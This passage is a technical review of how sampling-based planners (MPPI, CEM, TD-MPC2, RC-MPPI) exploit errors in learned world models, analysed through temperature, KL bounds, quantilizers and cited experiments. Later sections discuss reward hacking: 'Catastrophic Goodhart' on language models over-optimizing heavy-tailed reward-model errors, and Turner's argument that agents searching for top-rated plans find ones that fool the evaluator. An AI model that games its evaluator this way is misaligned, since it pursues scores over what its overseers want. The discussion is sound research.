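$\bar V$ is the mean of several value networks. When the gate $g_t$ is 0, the planner replaces the rollout after the next state with that state's estimated value, and when $g_t$ is 1, it relies fully on the rest of the rollout. ELVIS lowers the gate where the mean value plus a multiple of the networks' disagreement is high.

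On 14 simulated control tasks, a horizon of 15 clearly beat a horizon of 5. Replacing the uncertainty-based gate with one that did not use uncertainty caused a large drop in performance. The long horizon therefore seems to need some protection against errors at later steps.

However, the gate doesn't protect against overestimated values. A state with a high mean and strong disagreement is a likely place for an overestimate, and ELVIS relies more on the value networks there.

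Evers and colleagues propose letting the planner choose a mixture of depths for each candidate action sequence to maximize the predicted return minus an uncertainty penalty. In a first test on a single state of an arm-reaching task, the planner started with mostly short depths and shifted to longer ones during the search. The researchers expected this because looking further ahead is more worthwhile when the action sequence is better. But later iterations also select more strongly for model error, so the shift could equally have occurred because the model overestimates the returns of deep rollouts. Executing the plans in the simulator would distinguish the two explanations.

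### What replanning corrects and what it hides

Replanning limits the growth of errors in the executed part of a plan. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.2$, an agent that observes the world after every action is never more than 0.01 from where its latest plan predicted it would be. If it executes 25 actions without observing the world, the distance can reach 4.7.

The planner still chooses each action based on the whole predicted future, so replanning can't correct an error that recurs in every search. The planner that tried to push the ball through the cup, for example, searched again before every decision and kept finding the same false shortcut.

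Tian and colleagues' experiments show how much replanning can change a planner's success rate. They compared one plan from a 30-iteration CEM search with the usual replanning procedure for each task. The last two columns show how much their round-trip check added in each case.

| Task | One plan | With replanning | Gain from check, one plan | Gain from check, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
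| Cube | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The increase on Wall from 0.39 to 0.88 has two causes. The replanning procedure used there stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse, and the first of these shorter searches solves 0.54 of the problems. The second plan solves about three quarters of the remaining problems, which accounts for the rest of the increase.

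On Cube, replanning adds only 0.06, perhaps because some mistakes there are harder to undo. An agent on the wrong side of a wall can walk back to the door, but an arm that has dropped a cube far from its target must pick it up again, using the same model that has just mispredicted how to carry it.

Replanning can hide the effect of model errors. On Wall, the planner's success rate with replanning is 0.88, and the round-trip check seems to add almost nothing, although it raises the success rate of the first plan from 0.54 to 0.66. That difference hardly matters for a simulated agent that can try again, but a robot's first failed plan could break something. An evaluation should therefore report success rates both for the first plan and with replanning.

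### When a short horizon fails

A short horizon is safe only if the terminal value correctly accounts for what happens after the horizon. Planners that minimize the distance to a goal image often have no such value, and they can fail when reaching the goal requires a simple detour.

Suppose an agent stands one unit to the left of a long wall, and its goal is one unit to the right of it. The only door is four units up. The agent moves one unit per step, and the planner minimizes the straight-line distance between the final state and the goal. Walking up to the wall reduces this distance from 2 to about 1. The path through the door is 8.2 units long, and the agent gets closer than 1 only on the eighth step. With a horizon of seven steps or fewer, the best-scoring plan is to walk to the wall and stay there. Replanning doesn't help, because each new search still finds that ending at the wall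 scores best.

The model in this example could be perfect, in which case the return gap would be zero. A designer who shortened the horizon to prevent exploitation would see the gap shrink while the agent stopped reaching the goal. At $L = 1.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error bound over the eight steps the agent needs is 0.17, which is probably acceptable compared with a distance of 1.

Delayed rewards cause the same failure. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 10 on the tenth step. A planner with a three-step horizon and no terminal value takes the first. A correct terminal value would credit the second route with about 9 after discounting. But if the agent has never collected the large reward, its value network has had no examples of it to learn from, and the planner will keep taking the small one.

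Depth averaging can worsen this problem. Each terminal value assumes that the policy takes over at that depth. If the policy can't complete a six-step detour worth 10, only the estimate at depth six includes the 10. The average over all six depths is then about 1.7, so the planner chooses a plan valued at 3 at every depth instead. Du and colleagues tested only tasks with frequent rewards, so their results don't show how long the horizon should be in such cases.

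When a simulator is available, a designer can find out what limits the horizon by repeating the perfect-model test at several horizons. If performance rises with the horizon in the simulator but falls with the learned model, prediction errors limit the horizon, and an ensemble or a gate like the one in ELVIS may make longer plans usable. If performance is poor with both at short horizons, the terminal value or the cost function probably doesn't account for what happens after the plan ends. The designer can check the terminal value by comparing it with the discounted reward the policy actually collects from the states where plans end.

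## What the temperature does in theory

Raising MPPI's temperature λ is the simplest of the proposed fixes because it changes one number and requires no extra model or data. A higher λ limits how far the weighted distribution can move from the distribution the candidates were sampled from. This limits how strongly the planner can select for model errors, but it also weakens selection for good plans. Most planners repeat the update several times, which removes much of this limit.

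### Where the exponential weights come from

Let $p$ be the base distribution, from which the planner draws its candidates, and let $q$ be any other distribution over action sequences. The KL divergence measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = E_q\left[\log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\right]$$

It is zero if the two are identical, and large if $q$ often picks plans that are very rare under $p$. Now look for the $q$ that maximizes

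$$E_q[\hat R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here λ is a price: each unit of KL divergence costs λ units of predicted return. The solution is

$$q^*(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = E_p\big[e^{\hat R/\lambda}\big]$$

To check this, insert $q^*$ into the definition of the KL divergence and rearrange:

$$E_q[\hat R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

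The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is negative except at $q = q^*$, where it is zero. MPPI draws its candidates from $p$ and weights each by $e^{\hat R_i/\lambda}$, so its weighted candidates approximate $q^*$.

Williams and colleagues derive the weights this way for costs, using a base system that receives random noise but no commands. If the noise has covariance $\Sigma$, moving the mean plan from zero to $\bar a$ gives a KL divergence of $\frac12 \sum_t \bar a_t^\top \Sigma^{-1} \bar a_t$. The penalty therefore works like a cost on large actions, as *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) points out. The derivation uses a duality between KL divergence and $\lambda \log Z$, which physicists call free energy (up to sign). Theodorou and Todorov had already used this duality in *Relative Entropy and Free Energy Dualities* to derive path integral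 control and an iterative version of it.

In the steering example with five equally likely candidates, the KL divergence of the weights from the base is 1.05 at λ = 1 and 0.03 at λ = 10.

If the model is random, the base distribution covers outcomes as well as actions. Weighting whole trajectories then shifts probability toward lucky outcomes, which the planner can't choose, as well as toward actions with higher predicted returns. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects by giving the KL penalty on the policy and the KL penalty on the transitions their own weights. Averaging each candidate's returns before computing its weight also avoids the shift toward lucky outcomes.

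### How the KL divergence limits overrating

The same identity bounds the average error of the plans that $q$ selects. Replace $\hat R/\lambda$ with $t\,e$, where $e = \hat R - R$ is the model's error and $t$ is any positive number. Since a KL divergence is never negative,

$$t\,E_q[e] \le \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \log E_p\big[e^{t e}\big]$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Suppose the model is accurate on the base, in the sense that its errors there average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with spread $\sigma_e$. The last term is then at most $t^2\sigma_e^2/2$, and the best choice of $t$ gives

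$$E_q[e] \le \sigma_e \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

The bound holds for any selection rule, including picking the best of $N$ candidates. That rule has a KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 4.7 for 300 candidates, so the expected overrating is at most $3.1\,\sigma_e$. The best-of-$N$ calculation gives $2.88\,\sigma_e$ if the candidates differ only in their errors, so the bound is fairly tight.

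For MPPI, the temperature controls the KL divergence. If all predicted returns lie within a range of width $D$, then $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|p) \le D^2/(8\lambda^2)$, and the overrating is at most

$$E_{q^*}[e] \le \frac{\sigma_e D}{2\lambda}$$

Doubling the temperature halves this limit, but the limit also depends on the base distribution. Gaussian noise around zero actions may include many action sequences that the training data don't cover, which would make $\sigma_e$ large from the start. A policy trained to imitate the data, such as the one in MBOP, is a more suitable base.

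### Independent normal errors

A bound on overrating says nothing about whether the plan gets better. Take the model from the best-of-$N$ calculation, in which true returns and errors are independent and normal with spreads $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_e$. Multiplying a normal density by an exponential shifts its mean and leaves its spread unchanged. Since $e^{\hat R/\lambda} = e^{R/\lambda}\,e^{e/\lambda}$, the weights shift the two parts separately:

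$$E_{q^*}[R] - \bar R = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\lambda}, \qquad E_{q^*}[e] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\lambda}$$

With both spreads equal to 1, the true gain and the overrating are both 1 at λ = 1 and both 0.1 at λ = 10. Error makes up half of the predicted lead in either case, as it does when the planner picks the best candidate. A higher temperature reduces the overrating, but it never raises the true return.

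If some plans are unfamiliar to the model, raising the temperature can reduce overrating by a larger factor than it reduces the true gain. In the earlier example, a tenth of the plans have an error spread of 3 and the rest have 0.3, while true returns have the same distribution in both groups. When λ rises from 1 to 2, the true gain, which is again $1/\lambda$, falls from 1 to 0.5. The overrating falls from 8.2 to 1.2, because the unfamiliar plans' share of the weight drops from 91% to 25%. The true return still gets worse because the unfamiliar plans in this example are no worse than the others on average.

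### One badly overrated plan in a thousand

A higher temperature can raise the true return if the overrated plans are bad. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a predicted return of 10 and a true return of −5, perhaps because the model misses a collision. The model predicts the other candidates' returns correctly, and these follow a standard normal distribution. The bad plan gets a weight proportional to $0.001\,e^{10/\lambda}$. The others share a weight proportional to $0.999\,e^{1/(2\lambda^2)}$, and their weighted average return is $1/\lambda$.

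| λ | Weight on the bad plan | Expected overrating | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 14.0 | −4.6 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The best temperature is about 3.3. Below that, the bad plan gets too much weight, and above it, the planner loses more true return than it saves.

A general rule covers both this example and the normal one. If $s = 1/\lambda$, differentiating the weighted average gives

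$$\frac{d}{ds}\,E_{q^*}[R] = \operatorname{Cov}_{q^*}(R, \hat R)$$

So raising the temperature helps exactly when true and predicted return have a negative covariance under the current weights. With independent normal errors, this covariance is always $\sigma_R^2$, which is positive. A designer with a resettable simulator can estimate the covariance by executing a sample of candidates and applying MPPI's weights. The covariance has the same sign as the regression slope $b$ computed with the same weights. On Wall, the slope for unweighted candidates fell to 44% late in the search but was still positive, which doesn't suggest that a higher temperature would help on an average problem, though individual problems may differ.

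These figures describe the whole weighted distribution, which a planner only approaches with very many candidates. A batch of 300 candidates has a 26% chance of containing the bad plan. Picking the plan with the highest prediction would give −5 in those batches and about 2.88 in the others, for an average of 0.84, which is better than every temperature in the table. With 9,000 candidates, the same rule would almost always pick the bad plan. Whether a high temperature is better than picking the highest prediction therefore depends on whether the search samples enough candidates to include the rare errors.

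### The plan that MPPI executes

The table also differs from practice because it gives the average return of plans drawn from $q^*$, while MPPI usually executes their mean. Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026) stress in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* that this mean need not minimize the original cost, even though $q^*$ solves the problem with the KL penalty.

The mean plan can be better or worse than a typical sampled plan. If the true return is a concave function of the actions, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the mean plan earns at least the weighted average of the sampled plans' returns. But if the weight is split between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the mean plan leads into the obstacle, as with MBOP's imitating policy. When one side has a slightly higher predicted return, raising λ makes this more likely because it makes the weights of the two sides more equal.

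Lei and colleagues also show what the temperature does if the model is exact. They bound two errors:

- The mean of $q^*$ differs from the best plan by an amount that vanishes as λ goes to zero, provided that there is a single best plan and the base sometimes samples near it.
- The planner's estimate of that mean from $M$ candidates has an error of order $e^{C^2/(2\lambda^2)}/\sqrt{M}$, where $C$ is the largest possible cost.

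Keeping the second bound fixed requires $M$ to grow in proportion to $e^{C^2/\lambda^2}$, so halving $\lambda$ from $C$ to $C/2$ takes about 20 times as many candidates. In simulations with a four-link robot arm, a lower temperature brought the ideal solution closer to the optimum but made the estimate from 5,000 candidates noisier. Centering the base on a good plan reduced the errors.

With an exact model, the only benefit of a high temperature is a steadier estimate. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback*, therefore lower the temperature λ to zero during the search. They lower it quickly while the weights are spread out and slowly once a few candidates dominate, and report convergence up to 73% faster than with existing schedules. With a learned model, reaching the predicted optimum more reliably could make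 exploitation worse, because that optimum may result from a model error.

### How repeated updates undo the protection

Most latent planners update their distribution several times per decision. If the result of each update becomes the base of the next, the exponents add up:

$$q_1 \propto p\,e^{\hat R/\lambda}, \qquad q_2 \propto q_1\,e^{\hat R/\lambda} = p\,e^{2\hat R/\lambda}, \qquad q_n \propto p\,e^{n\hat R/\lambda}$$

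Applying $n$ exact updates at temperature λ gives the same distribution as a single update at λ/n. In the example with the bad plan, one update at λ = 3 gives an expected true return of 0.20. Two updates give −1.5, and three updates give −4.6, the same as a single update at λ = 1. Each update moves the distribution only a small distance, but nothing limits its total distance from the original base distribution.

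Real planners don't represent $q_n$ exactly. Many versions of MPPI shift only the mean of a Gaussian and keep its width fixed. If the predicted return is linear in the actions, each update moves the mean by the same amount and the λ/n rule is still exact. If the predicted return has a peak, repeated updates can go even further than the rule says. Suppose one action has a predicted return of $-\frac{k}{2}(a - 1)^2$, the base is centered at zero with variance $\sigma^2$, and $k\sigma^2/\lambda = 0.5$. Each update then closes a third of the remaining distance to the peak at 1:

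| Search | Distance covered toward the model's optimum |
|---|---|
| One update at λ | 33% |
| One update at λ/6 | 75% |
| Six updates at λ, no correction | 91% |
| Six updates at λ, corrected to the original base | 33% |

Without the correction, the mean eventually reaches the model's optimum at any temperature, so λ only sets the speed.

The correction multiplies each weight by $p(a)/q_k(a)$, the ratio of the candidate's probability under the original base to its probability under the current proposal. Every iteration then estimates the same $q^*$, and further iterations only improve the estimate. For Gaussian noise $\epsilon_t$ around a mean plan $\bar a_t$ and a base centered at zero, this amounts to subtracting

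$$\lambda \sum_t \bar a_t^\top \Sigma^{-1} \epsilon_t$$

from the candidate's predicted return. Williams and colleagues include this term, and many planners for latent world models leave it out. A designer who wants λ to limit exploitation needs to put it back, and preferably to choose a base that resembles the training data instead of zero actions.

Warm starts have the same effect as extra iterations. An action enters the plan as its last step, and the planner revises it in every search until it is executed. With a horizon of $H$ steps and $n$ updates per search, an action can be updated up to $nH$ times. The correction also removes this effect, because it uses the previous plan only to choose where to sample.

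### TD-MPC2's settings

TD-MPC2 runs six iterations per decision at λ = 2, with a horizon of three steps and no correction. Six exact updates at λ = 2 equal one at λ = 1/3. With the warm start, an action can go through up to 18 updates before it is executed, which would correspond to λ = 0.11. This overstates the accumulation, because each search starts from a newly observed state and resets the width of the proposal. Still, the planner is much less cautious than λ = 2 suggests.

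Raising the temperature also can't make TD-MPC2's elite selection less strict. Keeping the top eighth of the candidates (64 of 512) gives a KL divergence of $\log 8 = 2.1$, even if all elites get equal weight. If the planner could refit its distribution exactly, six rounds would leave the top $1/8^6$ of the original distribution, or one plan in 262,144. The KL divergence would then be 12.5, and the bound on overrating would be $5\,\sigma_e$.

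At an infinite temperature, the bad plan's share of the distribution rises eightfold per round because the plan always ranks among the elites. Its share starts at 0.1% and reaches 0.8% after one round, 6.4% after two, 51% after three and 100% after four.

A Gaussian can't follow a single odd plan in this way. The calculation is more realistic for errors that cover a whole region of plans, such as the underrated large movements on Wall. Fewer iterations or more elites would limit this selection more directly than a higher λ would.

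### RC-MPPI's bound on distorted weights

A different argument for a higher temperature looks at the weights themselves. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, compare the weights that MPPI computes from predicted costs with the ones it would compute from true costs. If no candidate's cost is wrong by more than $\Delta$, the absolute differences between the two sets of weights add up to at most

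$$\sum_i \left|w_i^{\text{true}} - w_i^{\text{predicted}}\right| \le \frac{2\Delta}{\lambda}$$

The RC-MPPI controller keeps a running average $\bar s$ of the distance between each observed state and the state predicted one step earlier. It sets the temperature to $\lambda = \lambda_0(1 + \kappa \bar s)$, up to a maximum, so that predicted costs affect the weighting of sampled trajectories less when recent prediction errors are large.

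In the steering example, where the model overrates candidate A by 7, the sum of differences is 1.67 at λ = 1 and 0.23 at λ = 10, out of a maximum of 2. The average true return of the weighted candidates rises from 3.7 to 5.2, but choosing at random would give 5 on average, and choosing candidate B would give 8. The weights at λ = 10 are nearly right mainly because both sets of weights are nearly uniform. Yoon and Kim similarly note that an infinite temperature reduces MPPI to averaging random plans.

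The bound also requires a $\Delta$ that holds for every action sequence. Yoon and Kim obtain it from $\bar s$ by assuming that the mismatch doesn't grow over the planning horizon. This is reasonable for a physical model with a wrong mass or a slow motor, because its errors are similar everywhere. A neural network can predict the results of executed actions perfectly and still be badly wrong about an unfamiliar plan, and these are the errors that the planner exploits. $\bar s$ then stays low, and the controller doesn't raise the temperature until it has acted on the bad plan.

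A higher temperature also weakens penalties that the designer wants to keep. A collision penalty of 5 divides a candidate's weight by 148 at λ = 1 but only by 1.6 at λ = 10. RC-MPPI therefore also raises its safety penalty and widens its margins around obstacles when $\bar s$ grows, so that the penalty increases faster than the temperature. Other planners that raise λ should also rescale their penalties for dangerous states.

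### Quantilizers

Exponential weights have a weakness that no temperature removes: a plan can gain any amount of weight if its predicted return is high enough. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a selection rule that doesn't have this problem. A quantilizer ranks the plans in a base distribution by predicted return and draws one at random from the top fraction $\phi$. No plan becomes more than $1/\phi$ times as likely as it was under the base. So for any kind of harm, even one the designer never thought of,

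$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{\phi}\,E_{\text{base}}[\text{harm}]$$

With $\phi = 0.1$, a quantilizer chooses the bad plan from the example with a probability of at most 1%. Its expected true return is 1.69, compared with at most 0.20 for exponential weights. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of plans, so a predicted return of 10 counts no more than one of 4, whereas MPPI at λ = 2 gives the plan with the higher prediction 20 times as much weight.

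A single round of CEM that executes a randomly drawn elite is approximately a quantilizer with $\phi = K/N$. The guarantee weakens once the planner refits and repeats, because six rounds with $\phi = 1/8$ can make a plan up to $8^6 = 262{,}144$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The guarantee also depends on that distribution. If a tenth of the sampled plans would break the robot, the top tenth could consist entirely of those plans.

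Clipping the predicted returns brings MPPI closer to a quantilizer. If the planner in the example caps every prediction at 3, the expected true return at λ = 1 rises from −4.6 to 0.91. The designer has to know roughly what return is achievable, which is often easier than knowing where the model is wrong.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The example also shows why the size of typical errors is a poor guide to overrating. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.47. Independent normal errors of that size would cause an overrating of 0.22 at λ = 1, but the actual overrating is 14. The Donsker–Varadhan bound contains the average of $e^{te}$, which depends mostly on the rare, largest errors.

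In the extreme case, this average is infinite for every positive $t$, and the bound is useless. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) studies this case for language models that learn from a reward model, with a KL penalty that keeps them close to their original behavior. It proves that when the reward errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high predicted reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimizing the predicted reward also improves the true reward.

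For example, suppose a plan drawn from the base distribution has an error above $M$ with probability $1/M^2$. A distribution $q$ that puts 1% of its probability on such plans and otherwise follows the base has a KL divergence from the base of at most $0.01 \log(0.01\,M^2)$.

| $M$ | Chance of a larger error under the base | Average overrating under $q$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | at least 100 | at most 0.14 |
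| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | at least 10,000 | at most 0.23 |

The overrating grows a hundredfold while the penalty barely changes, so no fixed λ prevents the overrating. For MPPI, $Z$ is infinite at every temperature. As the number of candidates grows, the largest error eventually dominates the average.

Predicted returns in robotics usually have a finite range, which rules out heavy tails in the strict sense. The harm depends on how large the biggest errors are relative to λ. The bad plan's error of 15 was harmful at λ = 1 and nearly harmless at λ = 10. Bounded rewards summed over a few steps keep the errors small, but a learned terminal value with no limit on its output can produce much larger ones. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, but nobody appears to have made the same measurement for the world models in this literature.

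### Turner's objection to maximizing an evaluator's score

All these limits are meant to restrain a planner that still searches for high scores. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that designers shouldn't build agents that look for the plan an evaluator rates most highly. A sampling-based planner fits this description, with the learned model and value network as the evaluator.

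The argument is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so no learned evaluator is right about all of them. Some plans get a very high score by mistake, and a stronger search is more likely to find them. Adding a rule against suspicious plans only creates a new evaluator, which also has to be right about every plan. The designer then spends computation on producing misleading plans and more on trying to catch them. Turner is also skeptical of quantilizers, because someone has to choose the base distribution and the threshold, and there may be no threshold above which most plans are good.

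Turner illustrates the alternative with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, and as he gets cleverer, he finds ways to impress her without working. The other values hard work itself, so he has no reason to look for such tricks. Turner wants agents like the second child, whose goals guide which plans they think of. He doesn't object to an agent that thinks of five ordinary plans and picks the one it rates best.

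One reply from critics is that an evaluator only has to be right about the plans the search can find. The difference between CEM's adversarial rates on PointMaze and Wall supports this, since both used the same kind of planner and the outcome depended on which errors the model had.

Another reply is that the alternative moves the problem into training. If the mother sometimes rewards the second child for work that only looks hard, he may learn to value the appearance of hard work and pursue it just as cleverly. Considering only a few plans also does not help by itself, because whatever generates them, such as TD-MPC2's policy, can favor overrated plans.

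The debate also covered an agent whose design is almost identical to MPPI. The agent samples possible futures with probability proportional to $e^{U/T}$, where $U$ is its rating of a future and $T$ is a temperature. Its proponent used it to argue that a capable planner needs a rating that stays reliable under intensive search. An opponent answered with a comparison to images. A program that optimizes pixels to raise a face detector's score soon produces nonsense that the detector classifies as a face. But if a generator trained on photographs of faces produces 10,000 images, the five that the detector rates highest will probably still be faces. This selection is strong, with a KL divergence of about 7.6 nats from the generator's distribution, and it would be safe only because nearly all of the generator's images are faces.

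## Whether a higher temperature reduces exploitation in practice

Testing whether a higher temperature λ reduces exploitation requires varying λ alone and comparing predicted with true returns. None of the three most relevant experiments meets both requirements, so the benefit of a higher λ remains unproven. Yoon and Kim tested their RC-MPPI controller, which changes λ together with three other settings, and measured success, safety and efficiency but not the gap between predicted and true returns. In *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, Fu and Ning (2026) varied λ alone in a learned world model but didn't measure this gap either. Tian and colleagues measured exploitation, but they compared MPPI with CEM instead of varying the temperature.

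### RC-MPPI's simulations

In the first of Yoon and Kim's two simulations, a point mass had to reach a goal behind a round obstacle. The planner's model assumed that the mass responded to commands immediately, but the simulated actuators lagged by 0.9 seconds. In the second, a two-link arm had to reach past an obstacle. The planner's model set the second link's mass to 0.5 kg, when it was actually 0.8 kg, and ignored an actuator lag that was shorter than in the first simulation. The table shows averages over 50 trials per controller.

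| | Point mass, plain MPPI | Point mass, RC-MPPI | Arm, plain MPPI | Arm, RC-MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Time steps in violation | 4.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Time steps to the goal | 233 | 249 | 101 | 26 |

Plain MPPI was probably exploiting its model in the first task. A model without lag predicts that the mass can turn away from the obstacle at the last moment, so plans that pass very close to the obstacle score better than they should. RC-MPPI clearly made the controller safer, but the temperature may have contributed little.

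RC-MPPI changes four parameters as its running average of prediction errors, $\bar s$, grows. At $\bar s = 0.2$ in the point-mass task, the temperature doubles, the planner treats the obstacle's radius as 1.7 m instead of 1.5 m, the sampling noise shrinks by 9%, and the collision penalty rises. The larger radius alone would keep the mass further from the obstacle.

The effect of the narrower noise is especially hard to separate from that of the temperature. When the cost is quadratic, the distance an MPPI update moves the plan depends on $\sigma^2/\lambda$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the sampling noise. Shrinking the noise therefore makes the update smaller, just as raising the temperature $\lambda$ does. Yoon and Kim would have to switch off each of the four changes in turn to show which ones matter.

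Even then, the result might not carry over to learned models, because Yoon and Kim wrote their models by hand. A wrong mass or a missing lag affects most plans in a similar way, whereas a neural network's errors about unfamiliar plans can differ from one plan to the next.

### A temperature sweep in a learned world model

Fu and Ning varied λ from 0.25 to 512 on four tasks. They used LeWorldModel and two variants they trained with an extra loss term to make planning easier. They ran 150 episodes per setting. Each episode allowed two searches, and each search used 128 candidates and 30 updates.

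Very low and very high temperatures both worked badly, while a broad range of values in between worked well. Fu and Ning attribute the poor results at low temperatures to the weights collapsing onto one or a few candidates, which makes the updates noisy. At high temperatures, poor candidates get almost as much weight as good ones. Neither explanation involves model error, and a planner with a perfect model could show the same pattern.

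The table shows the temperature they chose for each task, the success rates of MPPI and CEM with the original LeWorldModel, and the adversarial rate that Tian and colleagues measured for CEM.

| Task | Chosen λ | MPPI success | CEM success | CEM's adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 4 | 64.0% | 89.3% | 8% |
| Cube | 64 | 59.3% | 63.3% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 128 | 92.0% | 76.7% | 7% |
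| Reacher | 64 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 47% |

MPPI succeeded more often than CEM only on TwoRoom, where exploitation is rare. On Reacher, CEM loses almost half of the problems it solves but still succeeded more often than MPPI. If soft weights protected against exploitation, MPPI should instead do best relative to CEM on the tasks where CEM loses the most plans.

This is weak evidence, because the two groups used different search settings and Fu and Ning let the agent replan. The chosen temperatures are also hard to compare across tasks, because each is a compromise that worked for all three models and λ is in the same units as the cost. Fu and Ning used λ = 0.000005 on Wall for a world model built on DINO features, where the cost is an average over many features.

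A larger problem is that the sweep hardly tests whether λ restrains the search. The planner makes 30 updates without correcting the weights back to the original base distribution. In Fu and Ning's own analysis, which assumes a quadratic cost, each update multiplies the remaining distance to the model's optimum by $1/(1+s)$, where $s$ is proportional to $1/\lambda$. Suppose that at some temperature $\lambda_1$ a single update covers half the distance, so $s = 1$. Thirty updates then cover:

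| Temperature | Distance covered toward the model's optimum |
|---|---|
| $\lambda_1$ | almost 100% |
| $12\,\lambda_1$ | 91% |
| $100\,\lambda_1$ | 26% |

The search ends in nearly the same place over a wide range of temperatures, which may be why the range of good values was so broad. Some of the failures at high temperatures may have occurred because the search needed more than 30 updates.

Fu and Ning's results contain one hint of exploitation. On Cube, MPPI's success rate averaged 64.4% over search lengths from 1 to 30 updates but was 59.3% at 30, so some shorter searches must have done better. The difference is about as large as the variation between random seeds, but it agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding that long CEM searches spoil some plans on the same task.

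### Noise at low temperatures

Raising λ can improve a planner even if its model is perfect, because a low temperature makes the updates noisier. When a few candidates have most of the weight, the new plan depends heavily on which candidates the planner happened to draw. Lei and colleagues also give their bound on this error in a sharper form, as a multiple of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2}{M}}$$

where $M$ is the number of candidates and $\chi^2$ measures how far the weighted distribution has moved from the base. In large batches, $M/(1+\chi^2)$ is the effective sample size, so the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{ESS}}$. In their simulations of a four-link arm, the error at a fixed temperature fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ between 500 and 50,000 candidates.

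Repeated updates can add up this noise. Many changes to a plan don't affect its predicted cost. For example, an agent can often move less early on and more later and still end in the same place. If the weights don't depend on such a change, each update shifts the plan in that direction by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{\text{ESS}}$, and nothing pulls it back. If the noise width stays fixed, the drift after $n$ updates is about

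$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{\text{ESS}}}$$

Over 30 updates, this drift is $0.55\,\sigma$ at an effective sample size of 100 and $2.7\,\sigma$ at an effective sample size of 4. In Fu and Ning's planner, σ is one standard deviation of the recorded actions, so a drift of $2.7\,\sigma$ would take many actions far from the typical training data, where the model is less reliable. The return gap could then grow at low temperatures even though the search didn't select the plan for its errors. Their planner limits this drift somewhat by including the current plan among the candidates.

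Changing the number of candidates helps distinguish noise from exploitation. More candidates reduce the noise but give the search more chances to find an overrated plan. Fu and Ning ran such a test, although they kept λ fixed on each task. They trained a network to propose a whole plan from the current and goal images, then let MPPI refine the plan in LeWorldModel. The table shows success rates in percent.

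| Candidates per update | Push-T | Cube | TwoRoom | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proposed plan only) | 84.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 |
| 8 | 77.3 | 60.7 | 79.3 | 46.0 |
| 32 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 91.3 | 46.0 |
| 128 | 72.0 | 89.3 | 98.0 | 62.7 |
| 256 | 62.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 72.0 |

On Cube, TwoRoom and Reacher, searching with few candidates ruined many good plans, and adding candidates largely prevented this. Noise explains this pattern better than exploitation does. On Push-T, adding candidates mostly made the result worse, as one would expect from exploitation.

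However, CEM started from the same proposed plans on Push-T and still succeeded in 92.0% of episodes with 256 candidates. If MPPI was exploiting model errors there, CEM must have avoided them. Another possible cause is MPPI's noise, which stays equally wide throughout the search while CEM's narrows. Comparing the predicted and true costs of MPPI's final plans would show which explanation is right.

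### MPPI and CEM on the same problems

Tian and colleagues tested both planners on four combinations of world model and task. The table shows how many problems each planner solved at some iteration but failed to solve with its final plan.

| World model | Task | Lost by CEM | Lost by MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 64 of 122 (52%) | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 15 of 104 (14%) | 35 of 110 (32%) |
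| LeWorldModel | Cube | 25 of 152 (16%) | 25 of 151 (17%) |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | 12 of 165 (7%) | 13 of 185 (7%) |

MPPI's smooth weights did not protect it on any of these tasks. On Wall, it lost 15 percentage points more than CEM with one model and 17 more with the other. The standard error of each difference is about six points, so the differences are probably not due to chance. On Cube and TwoRoom, the two planners had almost the same rates.

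This comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from a higher temperature, because the temperature λ controls how evenly MPPI weights its candidates. CEM gives equal weight to 30 elites, so its effective sample size is 30. If λ was low enough to bring MPPI's effective sample size below 30, MPPI's plan depended on fewer candidates than CEM's, even though MPPI gives every candidate some weight. A fairer comparison would set λ so that both planners have the same effective sample size.

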